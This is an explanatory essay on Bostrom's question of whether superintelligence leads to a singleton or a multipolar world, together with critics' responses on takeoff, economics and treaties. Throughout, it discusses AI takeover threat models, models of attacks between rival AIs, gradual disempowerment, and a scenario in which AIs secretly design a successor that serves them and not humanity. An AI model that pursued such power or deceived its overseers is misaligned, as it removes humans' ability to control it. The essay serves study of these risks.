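# Nick Bostrom on a Multipolar Outcome or a Singleton after Superintelligence

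## What a singleton is and how a lead in AI could produce one

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen to the world if machines reached that level. Much of the book concerns the control problem, which is how to make a superintelligence do what its makers intend. Bostrom thought this was hard and expected humanity to get only one attempt, since an unfriendly superintelligence would not let anyone replace it (preface, p. vii). He also asked whether the arrival of such machines would leave one power in charge of the world or many.

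Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a singleton. In a multipolar outcome, several superintelligent powers compete and none controls the rest. Under a singleton, nearly everything that follows depends on the singleton's values, so the result could be very good or very bad. In a multipolar outcome, competition also shapes the result, and economists and game theorists have tools for studying its effects (ch. 11, p. 159).

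### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, a short note that a journal published in 2006, Bostrom (2005) says that the agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. He says it can also control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a sufficiently powerful machine. It could also be a moral code or a system of treaties that enforced itself. Bostrom imagines a code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can check who else does, outsiders gain by joining, so the code may eventually cover everyone. The United Nations is not a singleton, because it cannot compel its strongest members. Even a world government would not be one if independent space colonies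 were within reach of Earth. A singleton may contain any number of groups pursuing their own ends, and its inhabitants might hardly notice it. According to a note in the book, one kind would be "more akin to an extra law of nature than to a yelling despot" (p. 276). All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to states to international bodies, and to technologies such as better surveillance and reliable lie detection. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. He cited two factors against a singleton, cryptography, which makes central control harder, and the chance that people will resist a singleton if its drawbacks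 outweigh its benefits.

This forecast is loose. It has no date, and its definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a world whose advanced cultures have all come to share the same values. *Paths to singleton*, a framework for comparing scenarios of AI takeover, assumes that a multipolar world can turn into a singleton but that a singleton never turns back. If so, a singleton becomes more likely as time passes. Bostrom was more careful and wrote only that a singleton *might* be permanently stable, given good enough security technology.

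### The head start and the takeoff

The book describes a much quicker route to a singleton than centuries of political consolidation. One AI project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination (p. 78). This could produce a singleton that nobody planned, just as a multipolar outcome could arise without anyone intending it (p. 159). Which outcome occurs depends heavily on how the leader's head start compares with the length of the takeoff, the rise of machine intelligence from roughly human level to superintelligence. The technology largely determines that length, and people may learn it only as the takeoff happens.

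Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries (pp. 63–64). To gauge how large a leader's head start might be, he looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile, and found that the follower trailed by roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months (p. 80). Lags like these are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

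If a project has a six-month lead and the takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts six weeks, the leader will have a superintelligence four and a half months before its nearest rival's machine matches a human. If the takeoff lasts six years, the rival will be five and a half years into its own takeoff when the leader finishes. If progress has come at an even pace, the rival will have covered eleven-twelfths of the distance, which makes the lead look like an ordinary commercial one.

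But progress may be uneven. Bostrom expects a crossover, after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. His example is a one-year takeoff, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start then reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover (pp. 82–83). The same holds for the six-year takeoff if its last stretch, from crossover to superintelligence, takes only three months. So the head start has to be long compared with this last stretch, but not necessarily with the whole takeoff.

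Bostrom expresses the rate of change in a system's intelligence as optimization power, meaning skilled design effort, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system (p. 65). After the crossover, the system's own intelligence adds to the optimization power. In one illustration, outside effort alone doubles the system's capacity every 18 months. Once the system contributes too, the next doubling takes seven and a half months, and capacity has grown a thousandfold just short of 18 months after the crossover (pp. 75–76). At its crossover, the leader would be about a quarter ahead of a rival following the same curve six months behind. When the leader reached a thousand times its crossover level, the rival would be at less than four times that level.

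Bostrom offered this model only as an illustration, and its result depends mostly on the assumption that recalcitrance keeps falling as the system grows. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential and the ratio between the two projects levels off instead of exploding, though it may level off at a large number if the doubling time is short.

Followers also narrow the gap by copying leaders, at least until they fall too far behind to use what they see. Bostrom thinks an AI might keep its secrets better than a company does, because its parts have no private interests and a rival cannot poach them (p. 79). He concedes in a note that the software could be unusually easy to steal, since a thief could carry it off on a memory stick (p. 275).

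### Would the leader use its advantage?

Bostrom's closest historical example is the United States after 1945, which was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union developed the bomb in 1949. In those years it may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one (p. 87). It could have tried to build a singleton by force, enlarging its arsenal and threatening to strike any country that started a nuclear programme. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated versions of this.

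The United States tried bargaining through the Baruch plan of 1946. It would have given up its nuclear monopoly, and an international agency under the United Nations would have controlled uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that a great power caught breaking the agreement could not block the penalty. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies (p. 88).

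It is doubtful that the advantage was decisive. In Katja Grace's online reading group on this chapter (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant objected that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, and that losing a few cities might only have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. If that is right, the episode is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because not conquering the world shows restraint only if a country could have conquered it.

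Bostrom lists five things that might hold back a human group, and argues that each would hold back an AI less (pp. 88–89). The first is that people get less and less out of additional resources, so a state will not normally risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of ten times as much. The second is that people settle for good enough, or refuse certain acts whatever the gain. An AI need not have these limits, but its makers might succeed in building them in, so the argument depends on whether they can solve the control problem. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu 2022), adds that for an AI with many objectives, the best overall plan may not be the one that gives it control of the world. Bostrom's conclusion can still hold. Diminishing returns discourage gambles, but even an AI with modest wants has little reason to turn down a takeover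 that is easy and safe.

The third restraint is uncertainty. Revolutions often disappoint the people who start them, which makes people hesitate before taking an irreversible step without precedent. A superintelligence might foresee the consequences more clearly, but it would also need to know what its rivals have. Wu notes that some of them may be working in secret, and better reasoning can only partly make up for missing evidence.

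Human conspirators also have reason to fear one another. Suppose sixty people out of a hundred seize power and shut out the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could turn on the remaining fifteen. Each of the original hundred therefore has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. A single unified AI does not face this problem. Bostrom admits that the problem returns if a group of humans controls the AI, although they may by then have new ways of binding themselves to an agreement (p. 277). It also returns if the AI is not one agent in the relevant sense. Grace points out that copies of a very capable system may work for many different owners, in which case their combined ability gives no single party an advantage.

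The last restraint is the damage that conquest would cause. Conquest by nuclear war would have been enormously destructive even if only one country had nuclear weapons. A leader would be much more tempted if it could disarm every other country at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or simply persuade foreign populations to lay down their arms. Bostrom's case seems strongest here because it requires no assumptions about the psychology of machines, and it applies just as well to a human government that commands a superintelligence.

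### Hanson's objection

All this assumes that one project can get far enough ahead. Robin Hanson, an economist whose work on digital minds Bostrom draws on, has doubted that since before the book appeared. He argues that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, and that it rests on many separate skills and tools, so there is no one place to improve it. To outgrow the world, a project would have to improve thousands of components faster than everyone else combined, while everyone else was also innovating and selling the results to one another. Outsiders could also use better software to make still better software, and a project that hid its discoveries would give up the revenue it needed to grow. Responding to the book in 2014, Hanson drew on his nine years as an AI researcher in a passage that Grace quotes: "I never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference". AI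 Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records a later version of his argument, that most innovation consists of many small advances, with a few bigger ones now and then.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated this with Hanson in 2008. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky argued that past growth is a poor guide because the thing doing the improving stayed much the same. Science and writing changed how people used their brains but not the brains themselves, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code would change the thing doing the improving. Hanson answered that farming and industry had sped up growth by similar factors without any such change, and that the ability to alter oneself does not bring the wisdom to do it well. He also noted that Yudkowsky's theory so far addressed how fast the world would grow but not how unequal that growth would be, which is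 the more important gap for the question of a singleton. Yudkowsky replied that population and output are crude measures of how fast knowledge improves. That is fair, but it makes his own theory harder to test.

Bostrom's answer has to come from his reasons for expecting a sudden jump near the human level. One is that a machine at that level could quickly read everything humanity has written (p. 71). Today's language models train on much of the internet well before they reach that level, so this source of a sudden jump is largely gone. Another is that a project could run its new system on far more computers (pp. 72–73). This reason still holds, at least for projects that can get the chips.

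Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated in a guest contribution to Grace's reading group that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant replied that the team would only need to overpower a well-chosen part of the world, such as the major armies, and could steal what it did not produce. Christiano thought others were more likely to seize a rich firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs, but he agreed that a very fast and surprising jump could be decisive.

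A gradual takeoff could also produce a winner. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo grants that the future may resemble the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, but still gives a chance of 30% or more that one project could gain a decisive advantage. At those speeds, a six-month lead equals five to fifty years of industrial progress. The outcome then depends heavily on whether the leader sells its progress. *Paths to singleton* observes that if the leader profits most by renting out its AI, rivals with money can use the best available intelligence to build their own.

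### What evidence could settle it

The leading laboratories have so far sold access to their models, which fits Hanson's picture of progress spread over many firms. A narrow gap between the laboratories would also fit that picture, but it would not count against Bostrom, because both men would predict a close field before the crossover. In Bostrom's illustrative model, a rival three months behind trails by only about a tenth when the leader reaches that point. Comparisons of public models also leave out any that the laboratories keep private.

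The pace of progress is also hard to interpret. AI could do a growing share of a laboratory's research without any visible speed-up if the remaining problems get harder as quickly as AI's help improves. The top and bottom of Bostrom's fraction would then rise together, leaving its value unchanged.

A better test would track the capability gap over several years. Hanson's position would become much harder to defend if the gap widened while the lag in months stayed the same, and if the share of work that needs people fell sharply.

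## What competition among many superintelligences would do

If no project pulls far enough ahead, several superintelligent powers will share the world. To analyse how they would compete, Bostrom starts from an economy with little regulation, strong property rights and a moderately rapid arrival of cheap digital minds (ch. 11, p. 160). He calls this the easiest multipolar outcome to analyse, without claiming that it is the most likely or the best (p. 286). His argument begins with lost wages and ends with a civilisation that has no conscious beings, and each step requires a further assumption.

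### Wages and capital

Technology can raise the value of labour and later replace it. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, and the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900. Then cars and tractors replaced them, and the number of horses fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s (p. 161). If machines become cheaper and better than people at nearly every job, no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs, which may be less than a person needs to live on.

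Horse numbers later recovered to nearly 10 million because richer Americans could afford to ride for pleasure (pp. 162–163). Some human jobs could survive in the same way if wealthy customers prefer human artists, athletes or servants, but Bostrom suspects that preference would change if the machine version were good enough.

The economist Tyler Cowen rejects the premise. In a talk that Grace's reading group quotes in *Superintelligence 17*, he says that "smart machines will always be complements and not substitutes". He expects that a doctor, for example, would become a coach, friend and persuader. People who work well with machines would become extremely rich and would hire the rest as personal servants, since there are always gains from trade. But gains from trade don't guarantee that people can sell their work for enough to buy food. Grace comments that once a machine can do everything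 a person can, it is hard to see how the person could earn more than the machine costs to run. The servants' income would then depend on a preference for human company, much as horses today depend on people's fondness for riding. Cowen and Bostrom disagree largely about how big the market for human company would be.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which computers first take the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, and human wages rise along with computer productivity. Once computers do most jobs, the substitution of computers for workers can dominate, and wages then fall. A long record of rising wages therefore can't show whether wages will eventually fall. Forecasts of when they would fall have done badly. *Learning more from horse employment history* recalls that the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1966. The comparison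 looked apt in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10%, but unemployment has mostly stayed far below that level since. Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), still expects human labour to become obsolete if superintelligence arrives and all goes well.

Unlike horses, people own capital. Owners of capital have long received about 30% of world income and workers the other 70%. If AI counts as capital and wages fall to almost nothing, the owners' share would rise to nearly 100% (pp. 161–162). Output would also grow enormously. If it grew a hundredfold, income from capital would grow more than three hundredfold, so even small savings could become a fortune.

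Many people have no savings, and in Denmark and Sweden 30% of the population report negative wealth. People without savings would depend on pension funds, charity or the state. Bostrom calculates that paying seven billion people $90,000 a year would cost $630 trillion, ten times world output when he wrote. After two more centuries of growth at the twentieth century's pace, it would cost about 3% of output, and an intelligence explosion could produce that growth much sooner (p. 287).

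For this to work, people must own the growing parts of the economy and be able to keep them. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that ordinary investors cannot buy a share of the whole economy even now. Index funds leave out most start-ups, middlemen take a cut at every stage, and investors have no control over what the firms do. Firms in the fastest-growing sectors often need little outside money and so have little reason to sell shares early.

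Bostrom adds that someone with both money and skill can earn more than someone with money alone. Machines would therefore earn higher returns than people, and their share of the economy would approach 100%, unless people had solved the control problem and could trust a machine to manage their savings (p. 165). Human wealth could still grow in absolute terms if property rights held, but those rights would have to last through a very long period of machine history. Bostrom credits the researcher Carl Shulman with observing that if digital society runs a thousand times faster than ours, fifty years of human life span 50,000 years of its history (p. 287). With a one-in-ten-thousand chance of catastrophe in each of those years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole period is below 1%.

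### Copying and the clans

All this assumes a fixed population. For most of history, people lived in a Malthusian condition, in which population grows until most people live at subsistence level. Bostrom thinks today's low birth rates are a brief exception, because natural and cultural selection favour those who want many children whatever their circumstances (p. 164). Humans would take generations to return to the Malthusian condition, but software can copy itself in minutes. A population that doubled every ten minutes would grow a billionfold in five hours if it had the hardware, so hardware supply would soon limit growth, and income per mind would fall towards the cost of running one.

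Expansion into space would only delay this. A participant in *Superintelligence 17* noted that the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and a population that keeps doubling will outgrow it.

Private property might protect some groups. Bostrom imagines clans that start with different amounts of wealth and make different choices (p. 165). Some spend what they have and end up poor. Others invest but reproduce without limit, until their members are so poor that deaths nearly match births. Clans whose numbers grow more slowly than their capital get richer per head.

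In a model with two clans of equal initial size and wealth, each clan's capital grows by 5% a year. One clan's population grows by 2% a year and the other's by 8%. After a century, each member of the slower-growing clan has about 18 times as much capital as its founders had, and each member of the faster-growing one has about 6% as much. If the two clans share everything equally, everyone has about 12% of what the founders had, and nearly all of them belong to the faster-growing clan. Redistribution spreads poverty in this model because clans can have more children without having less for each child.

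It would not do so if the aid did not rise with the number of copies. In the reading group's next instalment, *Superintelligence 18*, one participant proposed treating a person and all of that person's copies as a single citizen, with one basic income and a fixed number of votes. Each lineage would then pay for its own copying. The proposal would also address a problem raised a week earlier, that anyone who can make voters cheaply can buy an election. Others objected that most minds would still be poor, because they would live in the most crowded lineages. They also objected that the rules would need an enforcer strong enough to count as a singleton.

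Bostrom pictures most biological humans at the end of this process as idle and very poor, living on what is left of their savings (p. 166). Working would not help someone who earned one cent an hour but needed two cents' worth of extra food to do the work. Grace finds this outcome unlikely. She argues that people with some capital would do well unless others took it or the human population grew enormously, and neither risk seems large to her. She may be right about the first few human generations, but Bostrom's argument from selection is about a longer period, over which it requires only that a few groups keep multiplying and nobody stops them.

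### The working minds

The machines might be conscious, and there could be far more of them than us. Bostrom starts with emulations, digital minds made by scanning a human brain and running it as software. A business could copy workers when it was busy and delete them when it was not. Every evening, it could replace a tired worker with a copy saved after a good night's sleep. This would not suit a novelist, who needs to remember yesterday, but a shop assistant may need to remember only the last twenty minutes (p. 168). Employers would intensively train a few emulations and then make millions of copies of the best, choosing minds that did not fear being switched off.

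Bostrom thinks it would hardly matter whether these workers were legally slaves or free. Free workers on subsistence wages would have no more left over than slaves, and if the law guaranteed higher pay, investors could copy workers who liked giving the surplus back (p. 167). This assumes that employers can shape what their workers want and that the law lets them copy and delete minds at will. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* called selection for generosity fanciful, since workers on such wages have little to give, and thought the important question was whether enough people would agree to be copied for low pay. The participant also denied that being poor is like being a slave, arguing that emulations would work long hours but need never be hungry, cold, ill or in pain.

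Their owners could adjust their moods directly and would choose whichever mood made them most productive, so their happiness would not depend on their circumstances (p. 170). That mood might be joyful eagerness or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes, but Bostrom does not claim to know which.

Hanson is more hopeful. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world of emulations copied mostly from a few hundred exceptionally productive people. The emulations work most of the time for wages near subsistence, in pleasant virtual surroundings, while humans who own capital live in retirement. Hanson thinks many of these lives would be worth living. In a passage that Grace quotes, he compares people who recoil from such a future to parents about to disown a child. Foragers looked down on farmers, and farmers on industrial society, so he asks his readers to learn how these descendants would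 see their own lives before rejecting them, though he allows that some readers still will.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that short lives and low wages must be miserable. It works because emulations are recognisably human, so we can try to imagine their point of view. Bostrom expects the era of emulations to be brief, since they would soon design something better than themselves (p. 169).

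### What selection might remove

To save effort, an emulation might hire specialised modules to do its arithmetic, find its words and eventually make its personal decisions. Emulations that insisted on thinking for themselves would be like people who grow their own vegetables, and in a competitive economy they would lose out (p. 172). In the end, no minds resembling a person might remain, only software components trading services. If none of them were conscious, the society would have great wealth and technical brilliance but benefit nobody, which Bostrom calls "a Disneyland without children" (p. 173).

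Bostrom offers this as an extreme case. It requires that thinking can be split up efficiently, but he admits that a mathematics module may have to fit a language module so closely that outsourcing would not work. It also requires that the parts have no conscious experience of their own, which nobody knows how to judge.

Even if consciousness survived, play, music and humour might not. Play trains the young, but a copied mind already has its skills. Much art and display may have evolved to advertise qualities that are hard to fake, but a future mind could show its qualities by letting an auditor inspect its code (pp. 175–176). A participant in Grace's group asked why men do not already court women with an accountant's certificate. Grace answered that the first man to try it would look odd. Social norms like this could protect art for some time, though probably not among minds that their makers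 can redesign at will.

Evolution's record so far is not very reassuring either, because even if life almost always died out before producing intelligence, any observers looking back would still find themselves on one of the rare planets where it had not (p. 174).

Millidge (2025) argued in a talk that competition is less destructive than this. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that offers few niches, yet no one type has replaced the rest, because whenever one spreads, others gain by specialising against it. Human values also came out of harsh competition. Affection supports cooperation, anger leads people to punish cheats, and curiosity helps learners explore. Millidge expects AIs to develop similar values if they have roughly equal power, gain from trade, deal with one another repeatedly and remember who cheated. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit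 them, because general rules such as "do not steal" are useful only to minds that cannot work out every case.

Several of these conditions could fail. Millidge notes that AIs might read one another's thoughts, merge, or be smart enough not to need rules. Even if all the conditions held, the AIs might not extend their trust and friendship to humans. One commenter on the talk compared such a society to a world of corporations, which keep agreements and guard their reputations but do not matter for their own sake. Another expected the interesting cooperation to begin only after the AIs had outcompeted humans.

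### Are many powers safer for humans than one?

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein think humanity would probably be safer with many superintelligences than with one. In *The Polarity Problem* (2023), they suppose that any new superintelligence has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values. A single superintelligence would then give humanity a 10% chance of a good result, while in a large population about a tenth would be on our side. Humans might also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. They see the main danger as a long war between AIs in which humans are the civilian casualties.

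The comparison depends on the chances being independent. If every laboratory trains its systems in much the same way, one hidden flaw could affect them all, and a large population would then offer little more protection than a single system. The comparison also depends on the friendly tenth keeping its share. An AI that spends part of its resources on people has less to invest than one that does not, so the competition Bostrom describes would tend to shrink that share. Bostrom concludes that having many powers would leave the control problem unsolved and add coordination failures (p. 184).

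Humans could also lose all their power without the unfriendly systems targeting them or plotting together. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a long report on power-seeking AI in 2021, stressed that the total power held by AI systems is what matters. Many rival systems, none of them dominant, could each take a little power until humans had none.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues took this further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), whose argument doesn't require any AI to seek power. States look after their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need employees and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, even if every step looks sensible to whoever takes it. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages can more easily ignore its voters, and the companies can then use their wealth to shape the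 laws. This undercuts Bostrom's hope that people without capital could vote themselves an income. The argument is less convincing if citizens have AI advisers that serve them faithfully, because the advisers could warn them while their votes still counted.

### Would many powers last?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also modelled how likely each outcome is. In their simplest model, the leading AI takes time *A* to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The rival starts later, after a lag *L*, and takes time *D* to prepare a complete defence. The leader wins if *A* < *L* + *D*. If the attack takes ten days to prepare and the defence takes five, the leader wins with a lead of more than five days.

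Bostrom gave great weight to the length of the takeoff, but it drops out of this formula because the model assumes that it is the same for both AIs. Takeoff speed still matters indirectly, since a more capable AI can prepare an attack sooner. In one example, the lag is probably months while attack and defence take days, and the chance that one AI ends up alone is at least 92%. The outcome the authors consider safer is therefore unlikely unless the race is very close or attacks are slow to prepare.

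In later versions, the AIs weigh their possible losses and chances of success before acting. The leader still usually attacks, unless failure would do it great harm. But an AI that does not know whether it is ahead has reason to defend itself first, and each additional rival gives an attacker one more opponent to beat. The paper therefore favours making failed attacks more harmful to the attacker, keeping AIs unsure of their rivals' strength and giving defenders a head start, for example with software that finds and patches its own weaknesses. It recommends more caution about encouraging more AI projects, which would narrow the gaps between them but also make it harder to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system. The models leave out bargaining, which could change the result.

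Millidge made a different forecast in a January 2026 essay. To break away, an AI would have to double its abilities in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. Training a successor took three to six months, so a leader a few months ahead could train only one or two successors before its rivals caught up. Returns to extra computing power also seemed to be diminishing. Millidge conceded that an AI able to learn on the job, without training a successor, could improve much faster.

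The essay also argues that a modest lead might not become decisive, because an AI can be stronger than any one of its rivals without being stronger than all of them together, and the weaker ones have good reason to combine against it. Millidge's main example is strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which human players regularly gang up on whoever is winning. But those players can see the threat coming, talk to one another instantly, and have time to react.

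## How rival powers could become one, and the risk to liberty

Even if several powers survive the transition to machine superintelligence, a singleton could still form later. Bostrom describes three ways this could happen (ch. 11, pp. 176–184). A later breakthrough could put one power far ahead, organisations could keep growing until one covered the world, or the powers could sign a treaty that created a common authority. He does not say how likely each is.

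### A second breakthrough

Suppose two projects reach superintelligence a few days apart, and the takeoff is slow enough that the leader never gains a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom points out that a lead of a few days may matter much more afterwards, because machines might do research thousands or millions of times faster than people (p. 177). At a thousand times human speed, three days of research equals about eight years of human research. If another breakthrough comes within reach, such as self-improving AI in a world of emulations, the leader might complete it in hours, while its rival is still days behind.

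This works only if the rival cannot copy the leader's discoveries quickly enough. Bostrom concedes that the effect disappears if espionage speeds up as much as research does. The effect therefore depends on how fast the breakthrough is compared with everything else happening at the time. The same condition applies in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. Faster research shortens the time needed to prepare both attack and defence, so the lag increasingly decides the outcome unless it shrinks too.

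*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the political problems of very rapid progress, predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. A breakthrough that creates a sudden lead is therefore easier to imagine in software than in nanotechnology, Bostrom's other example.

Bostrom suspects that a power would be more willing to use an advantage gained at this stage, because it would have superintelligent advice and less reason to fear retaliation. The prospect of losing nine-tenths of its population would hardly deter an aggressor if the dead were digital minds with backups (pp. 177–178). Shulman (2010) had described the same situation in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. Ordinary self-interested attackers would each face a 90% chance of death, but copies who cared only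 about a common goal would treat the loss as routine turnover.

But backups need computers to run on, and Shulman assumes the winner rebuilds its hardware with the spoils of war. That would be difficult if a third power had stayed out of the fighting and wanted the spoils for itself. Backups would also not reassure a government that still answered to biological humans.

### Organisations without internal conflict

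Firms and states become harder to run as they grow, partly because their members have their own aims, so managers have to supervise staff and departments fight over budgets. Shulman argues that emulations could avoid much of this by forming superorganisms, groups whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. Because members would accept deletion, a fresh copy could take on each short task, and Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour.

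Some people might agree to live this way. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer leaned towards the view that the person dies. Someone who holds the first view might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, if a copy from the night before carries on. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

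With wages near subsistence, even a small gain in productivity would let such groups outbid everyone else for hardware. A law against deleting emulations without their consent would help them further, because their competitors would have to keep supporting workers they no longer needed (p. 178).

Bostrom thinks the members of an organisation need not be copies of one person for this to work, as long as they all want the same thing. Makers of digital minds might give them a shared goal through motivation selection, which means shaping what an artificial agent wants. This would require only a partial solution to the control problem, because the goal would not have to be one that humans would have chosen. Organisations could then grow well beyond their present limits (p. 179).

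Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values have always been easier to maintain in small groups than in large ones. As parts of a large system adapt to different tasks, their values may drift apart, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. Resetting all the copies to a common template would stop the drift but erase much of what they had learned. Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade can deliver most of the gains Shulman describes. An emulation could even agree to the terms of its life before it was created. Hanson concludes that organisations would at most become somewhat larger than they are now.

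This seems right for ordinary business, and Shulman's paper does not show that growth would continue until only one organisation was left. But contracts are much less useful between powers that have no court above them, and they do little to stop an army from turning on its government. A government can rely more on soldiers who share its goal than on soldiers who have only signed an agreement. Superorganisms may therefore matter more for coercion than for production.

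### The treaty route

Superintelligent powers would have a lot to gain from an agreement. They could avoid wars and arms races, settle space at a sensible pace, and test new kinds of AI properly before using them. They could also guarantee everyone a standard of living and protect digital minds from abuse. A power with limited wants would prefer a guaranteed share of the future to a fight in which it might get nothing (p. 180). But countries today also have a lot to gain from ending overfishing and cutting their military budgets, and they mostly fail to do either. Bostrom examines three obstacles to agreement.

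Each side has to know whether the other is cheating. Inspectors cost money and may steal secrets, and they may miss a hidden weapons programme. Superintelligence would improve both inspection and concealment. Digital minds could design a weapon while leaving very little physical trace.

Reliable lie detection would help, because inspectors could ask senior officials whether they knew of any violations. An official could defeat the test by ordering subordinates to cheat and to hide it even from her, then erasing her own memory of the order. She would pass because she sincerely believed her country was complying. To prevent this, a state could submit its officials to regular tests of whether they intend to break any present or future treaty. The tests would have to start before anyone had secretly arranged to evade them (p. 181).

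Shulman's proposal deals with the risk of spying. Each side would contribute copies of its loyal emulations to a joint inspection team, which would run inside a program whose code everyone could read. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and their hosts would regularly reset them to an earlier state, so that they could report a violation but not pass secrets to their own side. The scheme depends on software that neither side can tamper with, even when both sides have superintelligent hackers.

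Detecting violations is enough to enforce a treaty if a cheat would lose more from the treaty's collapse than it gained by cheating. But if cheating might win it a decisive advantage, it would then have no reason to care how the others responded. The parties would need an agency strong enough to force any of them to comply. They could supervise its design jointly, so that all of them trusted it. Bostrom recognises that such an agency would in effect be a singleton, "a global superintelligent Leviathan" (p. 182).

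He is more hopeful about this singleton than about one that emerges from a race, because its designers might be superintelligent and so better able to solve the control problem. However, they would design it for the parties that had a say, and humans might no longer be among them. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, illustrates the danger. In one ending, American and Chinese AIs jointly design a successor to enforce a peace treaty. Both governments believe it will protect their interests, but it serves the AIs that designed it, and humanity does not survive.

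The parties must also agree on how to divide the gains. If two people can make a dollar together and each insists on sixty cents, they make nothing. Humans usually reach a deal with time and patience. Machines might bargain differently because they may be much better at precommitment, binding oneself in advance to a course of action in a way others can check.

Suppose a deal would produce a surplus of $100 and needs the consent of both parties. The first party binds itself to reject any deal that gives it less than $99. The second can verify this, so it knows it can have $1 or nothing, and if it cares only about its own payoff, it will take the dollar. Now suppose the second party had already bound itself to refuse any share below $50. Demanding $99 would leave the first party with nothing, so it would do better to propose an even split. Whoever commits first has the advantage and can use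 it either to protect itself or to take nearly everything (p. 183).

If both parties bind themselves to incompatible demands, they lose the whole surplus and may go to war. The advantage of moving first makes this more likely, because it gives each party a reason to commit before learning what the other has done. Bostrom hopes the parties would settle on some norm of fairness because each expected the others to see it as the obvious choice. He thinks human values might make such a norm more likely, if people manage to pass those values on.

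Bostrom expects the bargaining to end in one of three ways (p. 184). The powers might agree, perhaps almost immediately, and form a singleton by treaty. They might fight until one coalition won and formed its own singleton. Or the fighting might never end, and the future would then fall far short of what cooperation could have achieved. These outcomes leave out an armed peace like the one the United States and the Soviet Union kept for four decades. Bostrom could reply that such a peace would not survive a second breakthrough, but then the argument for eventual unification depends on how likely that breakthrough is.

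### What a singleton would protect and endanger

In his 2005 paper on singletons, Bostrom lists problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races and a race to colonise space in which competitors burn up most of what they find in order to travel faster. A singleton could also prevent a single state or person from using a new technology to dispossess everyone else, and change what competition rewards so that evolution does not eliminate what people value.

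The chief danger is that the singleton could be bad. When one country adopts a ruinous system, others may overtake it or intervene. Some of its people can leave, and those who stay can see that life is better elsewhere. None of these remedies would be available if one bad government ruled the whole world. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies within itself to reduce this risk. But this would be a much weaker safeguard than independent neighbours, because the singleton could end the arrangement whenever it chose.

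Shulman's superorganisms increase both the benefits and the dangers. A state could copy one carefully tested loyal mind billions of times to staff its army, police and civil service, replacing each copy before its opinions had time to change. There might be one such officer for each of the other residents. Shulman notes that this force could ban weapons of mass destruction and uphold a liberal democratic constitution, or impose permanent totalitarianism.

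Bostrom later argued that humanity might need some of these powers whatever happened with AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb from common materials, for example, ordinary policing would not be enough. The world would need enough surveillance to stop almost any individual and global governance strong enough to stop any state. Bostrom imagined AI monitoring everyone through wearable cameras and microphones. He did not recommend building this system now, and he acknowledged that a tyrant could misuse it. Nobody knows whether such a technology exists, but if it does, preserving liberty might allow it to destroy civilisation.

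### Whether a tyranny could last

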